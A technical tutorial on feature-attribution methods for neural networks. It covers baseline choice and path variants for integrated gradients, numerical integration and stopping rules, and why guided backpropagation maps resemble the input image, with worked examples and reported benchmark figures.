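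Averaging the scores from a black and a white baseline removes the blind spot, since no pixel can equal both. Xu and colleagues tested how well the scores separate pixels inside a human-drawn box around the object from those outside it, on 9,684 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the black baseline scored 0.710, an average over noise baselines scored 0.709, and black and white together scored 0.729. These differences are small, and the test measures agreement with where a person sees the object rather than with what the network used.

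A random noise baseline contains no object and doesn't hide all the input pixels of any one colour. But some of its pixels will match the input by chance, which leaves random gaps in the heatmap. Noise can also add local bright and dark spots, which Xu and colleagues blame for spurious marks in their heatmap of a starfish. Averaging the heatmaps from several noise baselines reduces both problems but multiplies the computation.

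A blurred copy of the input lacks detail in a way people recognise as missing information, but it keeps the overall colours and layout, so the network may still recognise something in it. Pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change when blurred, so the method tends to favour edges and texture over smooth surfaces. The user must also choose the amount of blur.

Sturmfels and colleagues also consider a baseline image that sets each pixel as far from its actual value as the valid range allows, so that no pixel can match the baseline. But this image contains a great deal of information about the original, so it represents absence poorly.

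### Averaging over training examples

Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replaces the single baseline with a distribution, usually the training data:

EGᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′))

The average is over random baselines x′ and random positions t between 0 and 1 along the path. In practice, each sample uses one training example as the baseline and one position, and requires one gradient computation. The scores sum to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baselines. A black pixel can now get credit because many training images are brighter at that pixel.

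The random draws make the estimate noisier. Sturmfels and colleagues found that, with the same number of samples, expected gradients were further from satisfying completeness than integrated gradients with one baseline. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients also often overestimate the importance of irrelevant background.

Averaging over baselines can also hide differences between their scores. If half the baselines for the example network are (0, 0) and half are (0, 3), the expected gradients are 1.05 for x1 and −0.05 for x2. The score for x2 makes it look unimportant because the scores from the two baselines, −0.5 and 0.4, nearly cancel.

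The choice of distribution matters as much as the choice of a single baseline. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) applies attribution to microscope slides of tissue, represented as sets of image patches. It argues that the dataset's mean favours the most common class, and that a random baseline may belong to the same class as the input, which blurs the contrast between classes. For a slide with a tumour, it instead samples baseline patches from slides without one. This suits the question of what distinguishes the slide from healthy tissue, but it does not meet Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that a baseline contain no signal, so the scores also depend on which healthy patches were sampled.

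Tests have not shown any baseline to be clearly best. Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images, replaced the highest-scoring pixels and measured how fast the logit fell. Baselines from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that a test can favour the baseline it resembles. In a second test, which removed a box around the centre of the heatmap, all baselines performed about the same and only slightly better than random scores. Newer methods mostly average over baselines, build sets of them or weight the candidates, according to *FRInGe* (2026), but someone still has to choose the candidates.

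### Baselines for text and tables

A language model first turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. There are no words partway between two words, so the path runs through embeddings, and the user adds up the scores of the numbers in each embedding to get the token's score. Sundararajan and colleagues use embeddings of all zeros as the baseline. No actual token has this embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents a complete lack of importance. For a translation model, they kept the markers at the start and end of the sentence and set only the other tokens' embeddings to zero.

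The main alternative to a vector of zeros is the padding token, which fills short texts up to a fixed length. Unlike the zero vector, it belongs to the model's vocabulary. But many models ignore padded positions, so training may never have given the padding embedding a useful meaning. In some software, the padding embedding is all zeros, so the two options are the same. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a bad baseline is harder to notice in text or audio, where a user can't easily check the result by eye.

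In tabular data, each column needs its own baseline value to represent absence or normality. The mean is convenient, but Higgs and colleagues warn that the variables may never all have their mean values at once, especially when there are many of them. In the blood-sugar example, a healthy patient's values would be a more meaningful baseline than zeros or the mean over sick and healthy people.

### Paths that bend

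The other way to change the scores is to keep the end points and change the path. Guided Integrated Gradients (Guided IG), Blur Integrated Gradients (Blur IG) and Spectral Integrated Gradients (Spectral IG) are all meant to remove the scattered scores that the straight-line path often leaves on irrelevant pixels.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) traces part of this noise to large gradients at pixels that contribute little to the output. In one photograph, the output hardly changed as brightness rose from 30% to 100%, but the gradients at individual pixels stayed large. Positive and negative contributions cancel in the total but still show up at individual pixels in the heatmap.

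Guided IG therefore changes the pixels with the smallest slopes first:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image, starting from the baseline.
2. Among the pixels that haven't reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute slopes.
3. Move only those pixels toward their final values, and credit them with the change.
4. Repeat until the image is complete.

Each step depends on the one before, so a computer can't process the steps for one image in parallel. The path can also stray far from the straight line. To limit this, Kapishnikov and colleagues include an option to make the path pass through several fixed points on the line, called anchors. More anchors bring the result closer to ordinary integrated gradients.

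Guided IG keeps completeness, implementation invariance and sensitivity (b), but it loses linearity because the path depends on the model. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the model x1·x2 has equal slopes in both features along the whole path, so they move together and each scores 1/2. For 3·x1, the feature x2 moves first because its slope is zero, and the scores are (3, 0). Linearity would require the combined model x1·x2 + 3·x1 to give the sum of these scores, (3.5, 0.5). But x2 again moves first, while its slope is still zero, and the scores are (4, 0).

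Sarpong and Commey also list symmetry preservation among the properties lost. Under the exact definition, interchangeable features with equal values have equal slopes, so they move together and preserve symmetry. A program that must select exactly 10% of the pixels may have to select one such feature without the other.

Kapishnikov and colleagues report that Guided IG beat related methods in nearly all their experiments. However, the method approximately minimises the total size of the scores along the path, so its heatmaps should show less scattered credit whether or not the network relied on the highlighted pixels. Its cleaner heatmaps are therefore weak evidence that it is more accurate.

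Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, adding up each pixel's slope times its change. Xu and colleagues designed it so that no intermediate image contains a feature that the original lacks. They cite a theorem that, under a few conditions such as treating all directions alike, Gaussian blur is the only filter that never strengthens a local bright or dark spot. The most blurred image serves as a baseline, although they describe the method as needing none, and the user has to choose the maximum blur.

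The path doesn't depend on the model, so Blur IG keeps linearity as well as completeness, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. Symmetry can fail because two equal pixels with different neighbours change at different rates. Xu and colleagues accept this, arguing that the symmetry axiom ignores where a pixel is. A pixel's brightness can also rise and then fall along the path, which makes the path non-monotone. Blur IG can then break non-decreasing positivity by giving a negative score to a pixel that can only raise the output.

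To test whether the path is natural for a network, Xu and colleagues recorded the last wrong label the network predicted before the correct one, for 50 images in each of 100 classes. They then measured the distance between the two labels in WordNet, a tree of word meanings. The average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for a straight line from noise, a modest gain for Blur IG. For lemons, though, the straight line came closer in meaning, with "jackfruit" as its most common wrong label, compared with "ping-pong ball" for Blur IG. In the test with human-drawn boxes, Blur IG scored 0.738, slightly above the 0.729 for black and white baselines combined.

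Blur IG also shows at what level of detail the network recognises an object. Most of the credit for a steel arch bridge came while the image was still quite blurred, but for a Maltese dog most came once it was nearly sharp.

### Spectral IG, and how much the path adds

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, also add broad structure before fine detail, but they let each image determine the order. They treat the difference between image and baseline as a matrix, one per colour channel, and apply singular value decomposition. This splits the matrix into simple patterns, each with a strength σᵢ, and the strongest patterns usually capture the large shapes. Pattern i starts to appear at the position

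sᵢ = (1 − ω) × (1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

and is complete at sᵢ + ω. Here σ₁ is the largest strength, and ω, set to 0.4, controls how much the patterns overlap. The strongest pattern appears between t = 0 and t = 0.4, and one with a tenth of its strength between 0.54 and 0.94. Setting ω to 1 gives the straight line.

Like Blur IG, Spectral IG keeps completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. Kim and colleagues also prove that it satisfies a geometric form of symmetry, in which the heatmap of a mirrored image is the mirrored heatmap if mirroring an image never changes the model's output. The original symmetry axiom covers any two interchangeable pixels. Spectral IG can break it because equal pixels in different places may brighten at different points along the path. With a black baseline, even a black pixel can get a nonzero score, because patterns added early may brighten it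 before later ones darken it again.

Kim and colleagues compared how quickly the network's confidence rises when the highest-scoring pixels are added first with how much confidence remains when they are removed first. On this measure, Spectral IG was best in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network, and it took about 16% longer than integrated gradients. Guided IG did worse than the straight-line path in three of the nine, which qualifies its earlier results. Three other ways of ordering coarse and fine detail scored lower than singular value decomposition. In text classification, where the strongest patterns in a matrix of embeddings needn't correspond to broad meaning, Spectral IG at its usual setting did worse than the straight-line path in three of four tests.

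A smaller experiment in the same paper varied the baseline as well, on 500 ImageNet photographs. Higher scores are better:

| Path | Black | Average colour | Blurred input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

With a black baseline, Spectral IG scores more than twice as high as the straight-line path. With a blurred baseline, its lead almost disappears, and with an average-colour baseline, Guided IG is slightly ahead. A user of ordinary integrated gradients could therefore get most of the improvement by changing the baseline. The measure uses only the order of the pixels, so it can't show whether each pixel's score is the right size. Spectral IG's results are similar across the three baselines, but its heatmaps may still differ.

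### A procedure for choosing and checking

Since no baseline suits every question, a user can at least make the choice deliberately and test how much depends on it.

1. Write down the comparison the explanation should make, such as "this slide compared with healthy tissue", and choose a baseline that represents it.
2. Apply the same preprocessing to the baseline as to the input, then run the network on it. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for attributions on molecules, justifies its baseline of zeros in this way: all its networks predict there that no pattern is present. If the output is not neutral, the scores explain the difference from that output.
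3. Find the features whose values are close to the baseline's. On a straight path, their scores will usually be small for that reason alone.
4. Choose a second baseline that differs from the first on those features, for example white or a set of training images after black. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) pairs a zero signal with random noise that has the mean and variance of the training recordings.
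5. Compute both sets of scores for the same output, with the same path and colour scale, and check that each set sums to the right total. Otherwise a numerical error could look like an effect of the baseline.
6. Compare the particular claims that the explanation should support, such as the sign of a feature or its place among the top ten. Keep the claims that hold for both baselines, and state the others together with the baseline they need.
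7. Report the baseline, the path and, for an average, the distribution and the number of samples.

The user should choose both baselines before seeing any heatmaps, because the most convincing heatmap may be wrong. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on images of digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encoded the answer. A simple edge detector outlined the digit, as a person would expect, while expected gradients highlighted the corner, which the network used.

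In the example network, x1 raised the output for all three straight-line baselines, with scores of 1.5, 1 and 0.6. But x2 lowered it only for the baseline (0, 0), so a report of that result has to include the words "compared with zero".

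## Solving the integral accurately

For most networks nobody can solve the integral in integrated gradients with a formula. Software instead computes the gradient at a limited number of points on the path and averages the results. Sundararajan and colleagues give this procedure:

1. Choose a number of steps, m.
2. For k = 1, 2, …, m, form the point x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).
3. Run the network on each point, and compute the gradient of the chosen output with a backward pass.
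4. Average the m gradients, and multiply the average for feature i by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
5. Add up the scores and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the two don't roughly agree, increase m.

A Riemann sum approximates the integral by dividing the path into m equal intervals and using the gradient at the right end of each for the whole interval. On a straight path the points don't depend on one another, so a computer can process many at once, but the work still grows in proportion to m.

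Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although their translation model was more strongly nonlinear and needed 100 to 1,000. Sarpong and Commey (2026) also give 20 to 300 as the typical range, but the number depends heavily on the network. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather-forecasting networks, recovered a median of 96% of the change in the prediction with only 4 steps. That median covers the targets with the largest forecast errors, and results varied considerably from case to case. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested 100 to 1,500 steps on four language models. The error in the total levelled off at about 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, but Qwen needed more, and the experimenters settled on 1,000.

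### Five steps through the example network

For f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)), with baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1), the gradient is (0, 0) until t = 1/2 and (1, −1) after that. Five steps sample it at t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Two of the gradients are (0, 0) and three are (1, −1), so the average is (0.6, −0.6). The scores are 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and 1 × (−0.6) = −0.6, which total 1.2 instead of 1. The total is too high because the sum applies the gradient at t = 0.6 to the whole interval from 0.4 to 0.6, although the output is flat until t = 0.5.

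The trapezoidal rule averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval, so it also samples t = 0 and gives the first and last points half weight. The average slope for x1 is then (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/5 = 1/2, and the scores are (1.5, −0.5), which are exact.

The exact result is partly luck. The kink at t = 1/2 lies in the middle of an interval, where the average of the slopes 0 and 1 happens to be right. Other numbers of steps give different totals:

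| Steps | Left ends | Right ends | Trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |

With 4 or 10 steps, one sample falls exactly on the kink, where software usually sets the ReLU's derivative to 0. The right-end sum then happens to be exact, but the trapezoidal rule is not. In general, if the slope jumps by J at a single kink, a left-end or right-end sum with m steps can give an average slope that is off by up to J/m, and the trapezoidal rule by at most half that.

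Another option is to sample the middle of each interval. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* notes that this midpoint rule needs as many gradients as a left-end sum and can be second-order accurate for smooth functions, meaning that doubling the number of steps cuts the error to about a quarter. The trapezoidal rule can also be second-order accurate for smooth functions. But a ReLU network's gradient jumps, so neither rule can guarantee that rate of improvement for such a network.

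### One gradient per piece

Sampling isn't always necessary. A network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling layers is piecewise linear, so any straight line through its inputs consists of a finite number of pieces on which the output has a constant slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, give an algorithm called ExactLine that finds these pieces. It starts with the whole line and goes through the network layer by layer:

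- A linear or convolutional layer adds no kinks.
- At a ReLU layer, a unit's input changes evenly from some value q at the start of a piece to r at its end. If q and r have opposite signs, the input crosses zero at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way, and the piece splits there.
- At a max-pooling layer, a piece splits wherever a different value becomes the largest in its window.

The gradient is constant within each final piece, so one backward pass at its midpoint is enough to compute it. Multiplying this gradient by each feature's change over the piece and summing these products across pieces gives integrated gradients without sampling error.

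In the example network, the inputs to the inner ReLUs are 3t and t, which don't change sign along the path. The outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1, so it crosses zero at t = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 and divides the path into two pieces. The gradient is (0, 0) on the first piece and (1, −1) on the second, where x1 rises by 1.5 and x2 by 0.5, so the scores are (1.5, −0.5). The equivalent network g, which subtracts the 1 inside the first ReLU, has an extra kink at t = 1/3 and therefore three pieces.

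Exact scores also let Sotoudeh and Thakur measure the error of sampling. They tested three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with a black baseline. For each test image, they followed the original advice and used enough left-end samples for the scores to add up to approximately the right total. The scores still had a mean relative error of 24.95% on the small network, 24.05% on the medium one and 45.34% on the large one.

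They then counted how many gradients each sampling rule needed to come within 5% of the exact scores:

| Network | Exact (one per piece) | Left ends | Right ends | Trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

These averages are somewhat low because they leave out images that needed more than 1,000 samples. To exclude lucky results like the ones in the example network, Sotoudeh and Thakur also required the error to stay below 5% with up to five more samples. The trapezoidal rule saved an average of 20–40% of the samples per image, though on each network it did worse than the one-sided sums for some images. The table also shows that solving the integral exactly takes a lot of computation. Most of the thousands of kinks barely change the gradient, and a few hundred samples are usually enough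 if the user knows how many to take. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore suggest first running ExactLine on a set of test images to find the number of samples that gives the desired accuracy.

*SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes a tool that includes the algorithm. Finding the pieces on 100 lines took 20.8 seconds for the small network, 183.3 for the medium one and 615.5 for the large one. Sotoudeh and Thakur also report that the official integrated gradients code switched to the trapezoidal rule because of their earlier results.

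On large ImageNet classifiers, ExactLine took over an hour in the 2019 tests, mainly because of the max-pooling layers, and storing the activations at every kink often required hundreds of gigabytes of memory. The algorithm also requires the network to be piecewise linear. Swain and Singhi (2024) point out in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* that this excludes networks with attention or layer normalisation, and so most language models.

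### Why a correct total isn't enough

Sampling gives the score of feature i some error eᵢ. The completeness check measures only the size of the sum e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ, in which positive and negative errors cancel. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for a smooth function, the gap in the total equals the numerical error in integrating the output's slope along the path. The paper uses this to justify the gap as a measure of sampling error, but the integral combines all the features, so the proof doesn't cover any single score. Swain and Singhi describe the gap as only a lower bound on the true error.

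The example network hides the problem. Its gradient is always a multiple of (1, −1), so both scores are off by the same percentage as the total. A different function shows how the errors can cancel:

h(x1, x2) = x1 − ReLU(x1 − 1) + ReLU(x2 − 1)

Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (2, 2). In the first half of the path, only x1 raises the output, and the gradient is (1, 0). In the second half, only x2 raises it, and the gradient is (0, 1). Each feature's exact score is 1. A right-end sum with one step gives (0, 2), and with five steps it gives (0.8, 1.2). Both add up to exactly 2, the correct total, because the output rises at a steady rate along the whole path. A single step would therefore pass the completeness check, even though it gives x1 no credit.

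A photograph has thousands of pixels whose errors can cancel in this way, which helps explain how scores on CIFAR-10 could be 25–45% wrong when their total was almost correct. Comparing the scores from two different numbers of steps can reveal these errors. For h, going from one step to two changes the scores from (0, 2) to (1, 1), while the total stays at 2.

The comparison has to cover the scores themselves, because their ranking can stabilise much earlier. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) explain a language-model classifier's uncertainty about an answer, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. They used expected gradients on four synthetic medical questions and varied the number of samples. With a baseline of zero embeddings, the token rankings were almost identical, with a median correlation of 0.984. However, the scores differed by about 34%, and the median gap in the total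 was 0.64, almost two-thirds of the scale. Someone who wants only the most important tokens might accept this, but the scores would be useless for measuring each token's contribution.

The gap can also be small when the baseline is wrong. Achara and colleagues compared each question with a version that lacked an informative test result. To match the two texts position by position, they had to realign the shorter one and run it with the longer one's settings. In one case, adding the test result lowered the uncertainty by 0.479 when the network processed both texts normally. After the realignment, adding it raised the uncertainty by 0.003. Integrated gradients accounted for that increase with a gap of about 0.00001, but it was the wrong comparison. Running the network on the baseline before and after such changes would reveal the problem without computing any attributions.

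### Networks that need one gradient

Some networks don't need sampling or a search for kinks, because their gradient is constant along the whole path from zero. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, derive this for networks whose output scales with the input:

1. Suppose F(αx) = αF(x) for every positive number α.
2. Differentiate both sides with respect to xᵢ. By the chain rule, the left side becomes α × ∂F/∂xᵢ(αx), and the right side becomes α × ∂F/∂xᵢ(x).
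3. Dividing by α shows that the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x.
4. With a baseline of zero, every point on the path except the baseline itself has the form αx. The average gradient is therefore the gradient at the input, and IGᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ(x).

Integrated gradients from zero is then the same as gradient × input, so it also matches the LRP rule that reproduces gradient × input in ReLU networks. Hesse and colleagues also prove more generally that if F(αx) = αᵏF(x) for some k of at least 1, integrated gradients is gradient × input divided by k. For example, x1·x2 has k = 2, so at (1, 1) gradient × input gives (1, 1) and integrated gradients gives (1/2, 1/2).

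A ReLU network without biases meets the condition with k = 1, because its linear layers, ReLUs and pooling layers all scale their output with their input. Both methods give the example network scores of (3, −1) once its constant is removed, but its output at (3, 1) also changes from 1 to 2. Because deleting a trained network's biases creates a different network, it isn't a quick way to explain the original, and the developer has to train without biases from the beginning.

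Hesse and colleagues did this for three ImageNet classifiers. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring ones, and the average relative difference between gradient × input and numerically computed integrated gradients:

| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
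| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.19 to 1.44 percentage points. The small remaining differences come from the sampling in integrated gradients, since the one-pass result is exact. The differences of 79–98% in the ordinary networks show that gradient × input is a poor substitute for integrated gradients when the condition doesn't hold.

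A network trained without biases must also output 0 for an input of zero. The one-pass result holds only for a zero baseline, so a user who needs a different baseline has to go back to sampling. Dimming an image no longer changes how the network ranks the classes, which made the bias-free AlexNet more robust to low contrast than the ordinary one. Hesse and colleagues don't claim that the accuracy loss will always be small, and they recommend testing it for each model first.

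### Placing the steps unevenly

For an ordinary network, a better choice of sampling points can reduce the number of gradients needed. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (Bhat and Raychowdhury, 2023) gives an example in which the probability of the top class reached 0.83 a quarter of the way from black to the photograph and 0.89 at the end. Evenly spaced steps would mostly sample the rest of the path, where the probability changes little.

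One method first divides the path into a few equal intervals and runs only the forward pass at their boundaries. It then distributes the steps in proportion to the square root of the change in probability over each interval, because direct proportion left almost no steps for intervals where the probability barely changed. On InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, this brought the attributions' total within 0.02 of its exact value with 2.7 times fewer steps than even spacing, and within 0.005 with 3.6 times fewer. Computation was 2.6 to 3.6 times faster, including the initial forward passes, which took 0.2–3.2% of the time. Using more than eight intervals made the results worse.

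These savings are for reaching a given total, but h shows that the total can be right while the scores are wrong. The method also places few steps where the output is flat, although Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the gradients of individual pixels can still be large there.

Swain and Singhi avoid that weakness by looking at the features' gradients instead of the output. Their method, RiemannOpt, computes gradients at 128 points for each of 200 images and estimates how quickly they change at each position, averaged over all pixels. It then chooses the sampling points that minimise an upper bound on the error, and reuses them for every other image. On InceptionV3, the gradients changed fastest about a tenth of the way along the straight path, and about four-fifths of the way along Blur IG's path from blurred to sharp. The relative error in the total was:

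| Path and sampling | 16 samples | 32 samples | 64 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, even | 70.8% | 37.4% | 16.6% | 6.6% |
| Straight line, RiemannOpt | 40.4% | 22.3% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Blur IG, even | 88.6% | 55.4% | 26.8% | 11.4% |
| Blur IG, RiemannOpt | 26.9% | 12.3% | 5.8% | 4.1% |

For Blur IG, 16 well-placed samples did as well as 64 evenly spaced ones. On the straight line, the saving in samples was less than a factor of two, and it had almost disappeared at 128 samples. Guided IG still had an error of 61% with 128 samples under either scheme, because its path depends on the samples.

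*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also found that adaptive sampling made little difference to ordinary integrated gradients, although it helped the paper's proposed variant. This fits poorly with Bhat and Raychowdhury's results, where the savings grew as the tolerance became tighter. A user with a straight path should therefore measure the benefit on their own network before relying on it.

With several baselines, the user can also use extra steps only for the baselines that need them. For one question with 128 baseline texts, Achara and colleagues refined only five of the integrals, which brought the average gap to 0.004 and the largest to 0.025. They checked each baseline separately because errors from different baselines can cancel in the average.

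### When to stop

The following rule combines the completeness check with a comparison of the individual scores:

1. Run the network on the input and on the baseline exactly as the path will use it, and record the change in output. Use 32-bit arithmetic if possible. In one of Achara and colleagues' runs, a 16-bit format produced infinite or undefined scores.
2. If the network has no biases, scales with its input and has a baseline of zero, compute gradient × input and stop. If it is piecewise linear and small enough, use ExactLine and stop.
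3. Otherwise, apply the trapezoidal rule with, say, 50 intervals, and then double the number. The old points remain in use, so each doubling needs gradients only at the new midpoints.
4. After each doubling, compute the gap between the total and the change in output. It should be below 5% of that change. If the change is close to zero, percentages are meaningless, so set an absolute limit. Achara and colleagues allowed an average gap of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.05 on their scale from 0 to 1.
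5. Compare the new scores with the previous ones. Divide the length of the difference between the two lists of scores, treated as vectors, by the length of the new list. Achara and colleagues required at most 0.10, and also a rank correlation of at least 0.95. They describe these limits as working choices, not guarantees.
6. Stop when the gap has met its limit at two successive settings and the scores agree between them. If the budget runs out first, report the gap and keep only the claims that didn't change with the last doubling.

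Two successive settings must succeed because one can succeed by chance. In the example network, the trapezoidal rule gives a total of exactly 1 with 5 intervals, but 0.9 with 10, 0.95 with 20, 0.975 with 40 and 0.9875 with 80. A user who started at 5 would therefore stop at 80, with scores of about (1.48, −0.49).

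## Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation is an ordinary backward pass with a different rule at the ReLUs. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as a way to show which part of an image activates a particular unit. Its heatmaps usually look much sharper than a map of the plain gradient, and it takes only one backward pass, while integrated gradients often takes dozens or hundreds.

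### Three rules for a ReLU

The rule combines two older ones. The ordinary gradient passes a signal down through a ReLU if the unit was active, meaning that its input was positive. The deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* ignores whether the unit was active and passes the signal if the signal itself is positive. The paper's reason is that feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, so a reconstruction of them shouldn't be negative either. Guided backpropagation requires both conditions. For a signal of 2 or −2 arriving from above, the three rules give:

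| Unit in the forward pass | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Active | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Inactive | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At all other layers the three methods do the same calculation, as Simonyan and colleagues showed for the gradient and the deconvnet.

Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule because their network had no max-pooling layers. The deconvnet gets its information about the image from the positions of the maxima in those layers. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) points out that without pooling, the deconvnet's result doesn't depend on the individual image. For the higher layers of Springenberg and colleagues' network, the deconvnet produced no recognisable structure. Guided backpropagation gets the missing information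 from the pattern of active ReLUs, and it worked equally well with and without pooling. Springenberg and colleagues judged the results by how sharp and recognisable the pictures were, and describe them as an "imputed" version of the gradient, not a true one.

### What the rule deletes

In the example network f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) at (3, 1), all three ReLUs are active, and the backward pass sends a signal of 1 to ReLU(x1) and −1 to ReLU(x2). The guided rule blocks the second signal because it is negative, so the result is (1, 0), although raising x2 from 1 to 2 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

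| Method at (3, 1) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation × input | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The guided scores sum to the output of 1 only by coincidence. At (4, 1) the output is 2 but the scores are still (1, 0), so guided backpropagation fails completeness. It also fails sensitivity (a). Between the baseline (3, 0) and the input (3, 1), only x2 changes and the output falls from 2 to 1, but guided backpropagation gives x2 a score of 0, whereas integrated gradients gives it −1.

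Averaging guided scores across inputs doesn't help, because x2 scores zero at every input, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out. The signal that reaches its ReLU is −1 when the outer ReLU is active and 0 when it isn't, so it is never positive. Averaging the guided scores along the path from (0, 0) and multiplying by the change in each feature, as in integrated gradients, gives (1.5, 0). Multiplying both scores by 2/3 gives the correct total of 1, but x2's score is still zero.

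No other processing of the map can recover the lost information either. Suppose the weight on ReLU(x2) were −0.1 or −1.9 instead of −1. The map at (3, 1) would be (1, 0) in both cases, although the output would fall 19 times as fast with −1.9 as with −0.1 when x2 rises. A user would have to go back to the network to find the size of the negative effect.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) states that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet cannot identify negative influence on the output. This is slightly too broad, because there is no ReLU between the first layer's weights and the input, so a negative weight there can still produce a negative score. For ReLU(2 − x) at x = 1, the guided score is correctly −1.

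The rule can also delete positive evidence. In the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 0.5, raising x raises the output by shrinking the subtracted term. The signal at the ReLU is −1, which the rule sets to zero, so x scores 0 instead of its gradient of 1. The function x − ReLU(x − 1) has the same output for every x, but its signal also reaches x directly, so x scores 1 at the same point. Guided backpropagation therefore lacks implementation invariance as well.

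### Why the map resembles the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) investigated why guided maps look so clear yet hardly change when the user picks a different class. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. All weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Let y be a small patch of the image, w a filter, and V the weight from the resulting hidden unit to the chosen logit.

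1. The signal that reaches the hidden unit is V. Guided backpropagation blocks it if V is negative, or if the unit is inactive because the filter's response w·y is negative.
2. Every unit that passes its signal adds V × w to the patch's part of the map.
3. With many filters, the sum of these terms is close to the number of filters times their average. V and w are independent, so this average is the product of two averages: that of V with negative values set to zero, and that of w with the filters of inactive units set to zero.
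4. The first average is a positive number that is the same for every class. The second points in the direction of the patch. Random filters point in all directions, but the ReLU keeps only those on the patch's side, and their sideways components cancel.
5. Each part of the map is therefore a positive multiple of the image patch, and the overlapping patches together form an approximate copy of the image.

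The proof assumes that all patches have the same norm, or overall strength. Without that assumption, the result is a copy in which faint patches are as strong as bright ones.

Both conditions at the ReLU are necessary to recover the image. The ordinary gradient keeps the negative values of V, which cancel the positive ones on average and leave noise. The deconvnet also passes signals through inactive units, so the filters average out to zero. With max-pooling, the deconvnet recovers the image too, though less perfectly, because the largest value in a pooling window usually belongs to an active unit.

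Small filters matter because the number of filters needed grows with the number of weights in each. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand 3 × 3 colour filters, with 27 weights each, are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, each unit has a weight for every value in the image, or 150,528 weights for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels produced a recognisable image of a cat, while a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. Even when the photograph was reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units did worse than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

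### What training changes

The theorem doesn't cover trained weights, so Nie and colleagues tested VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier. Guided backpropagation reproduced the fine detail of the whole photograph with random weights, but only part of that detail with trained weights. Trained filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges activate few units and disappear from the map. Later convolutional layers remove more patches, including much of the background.

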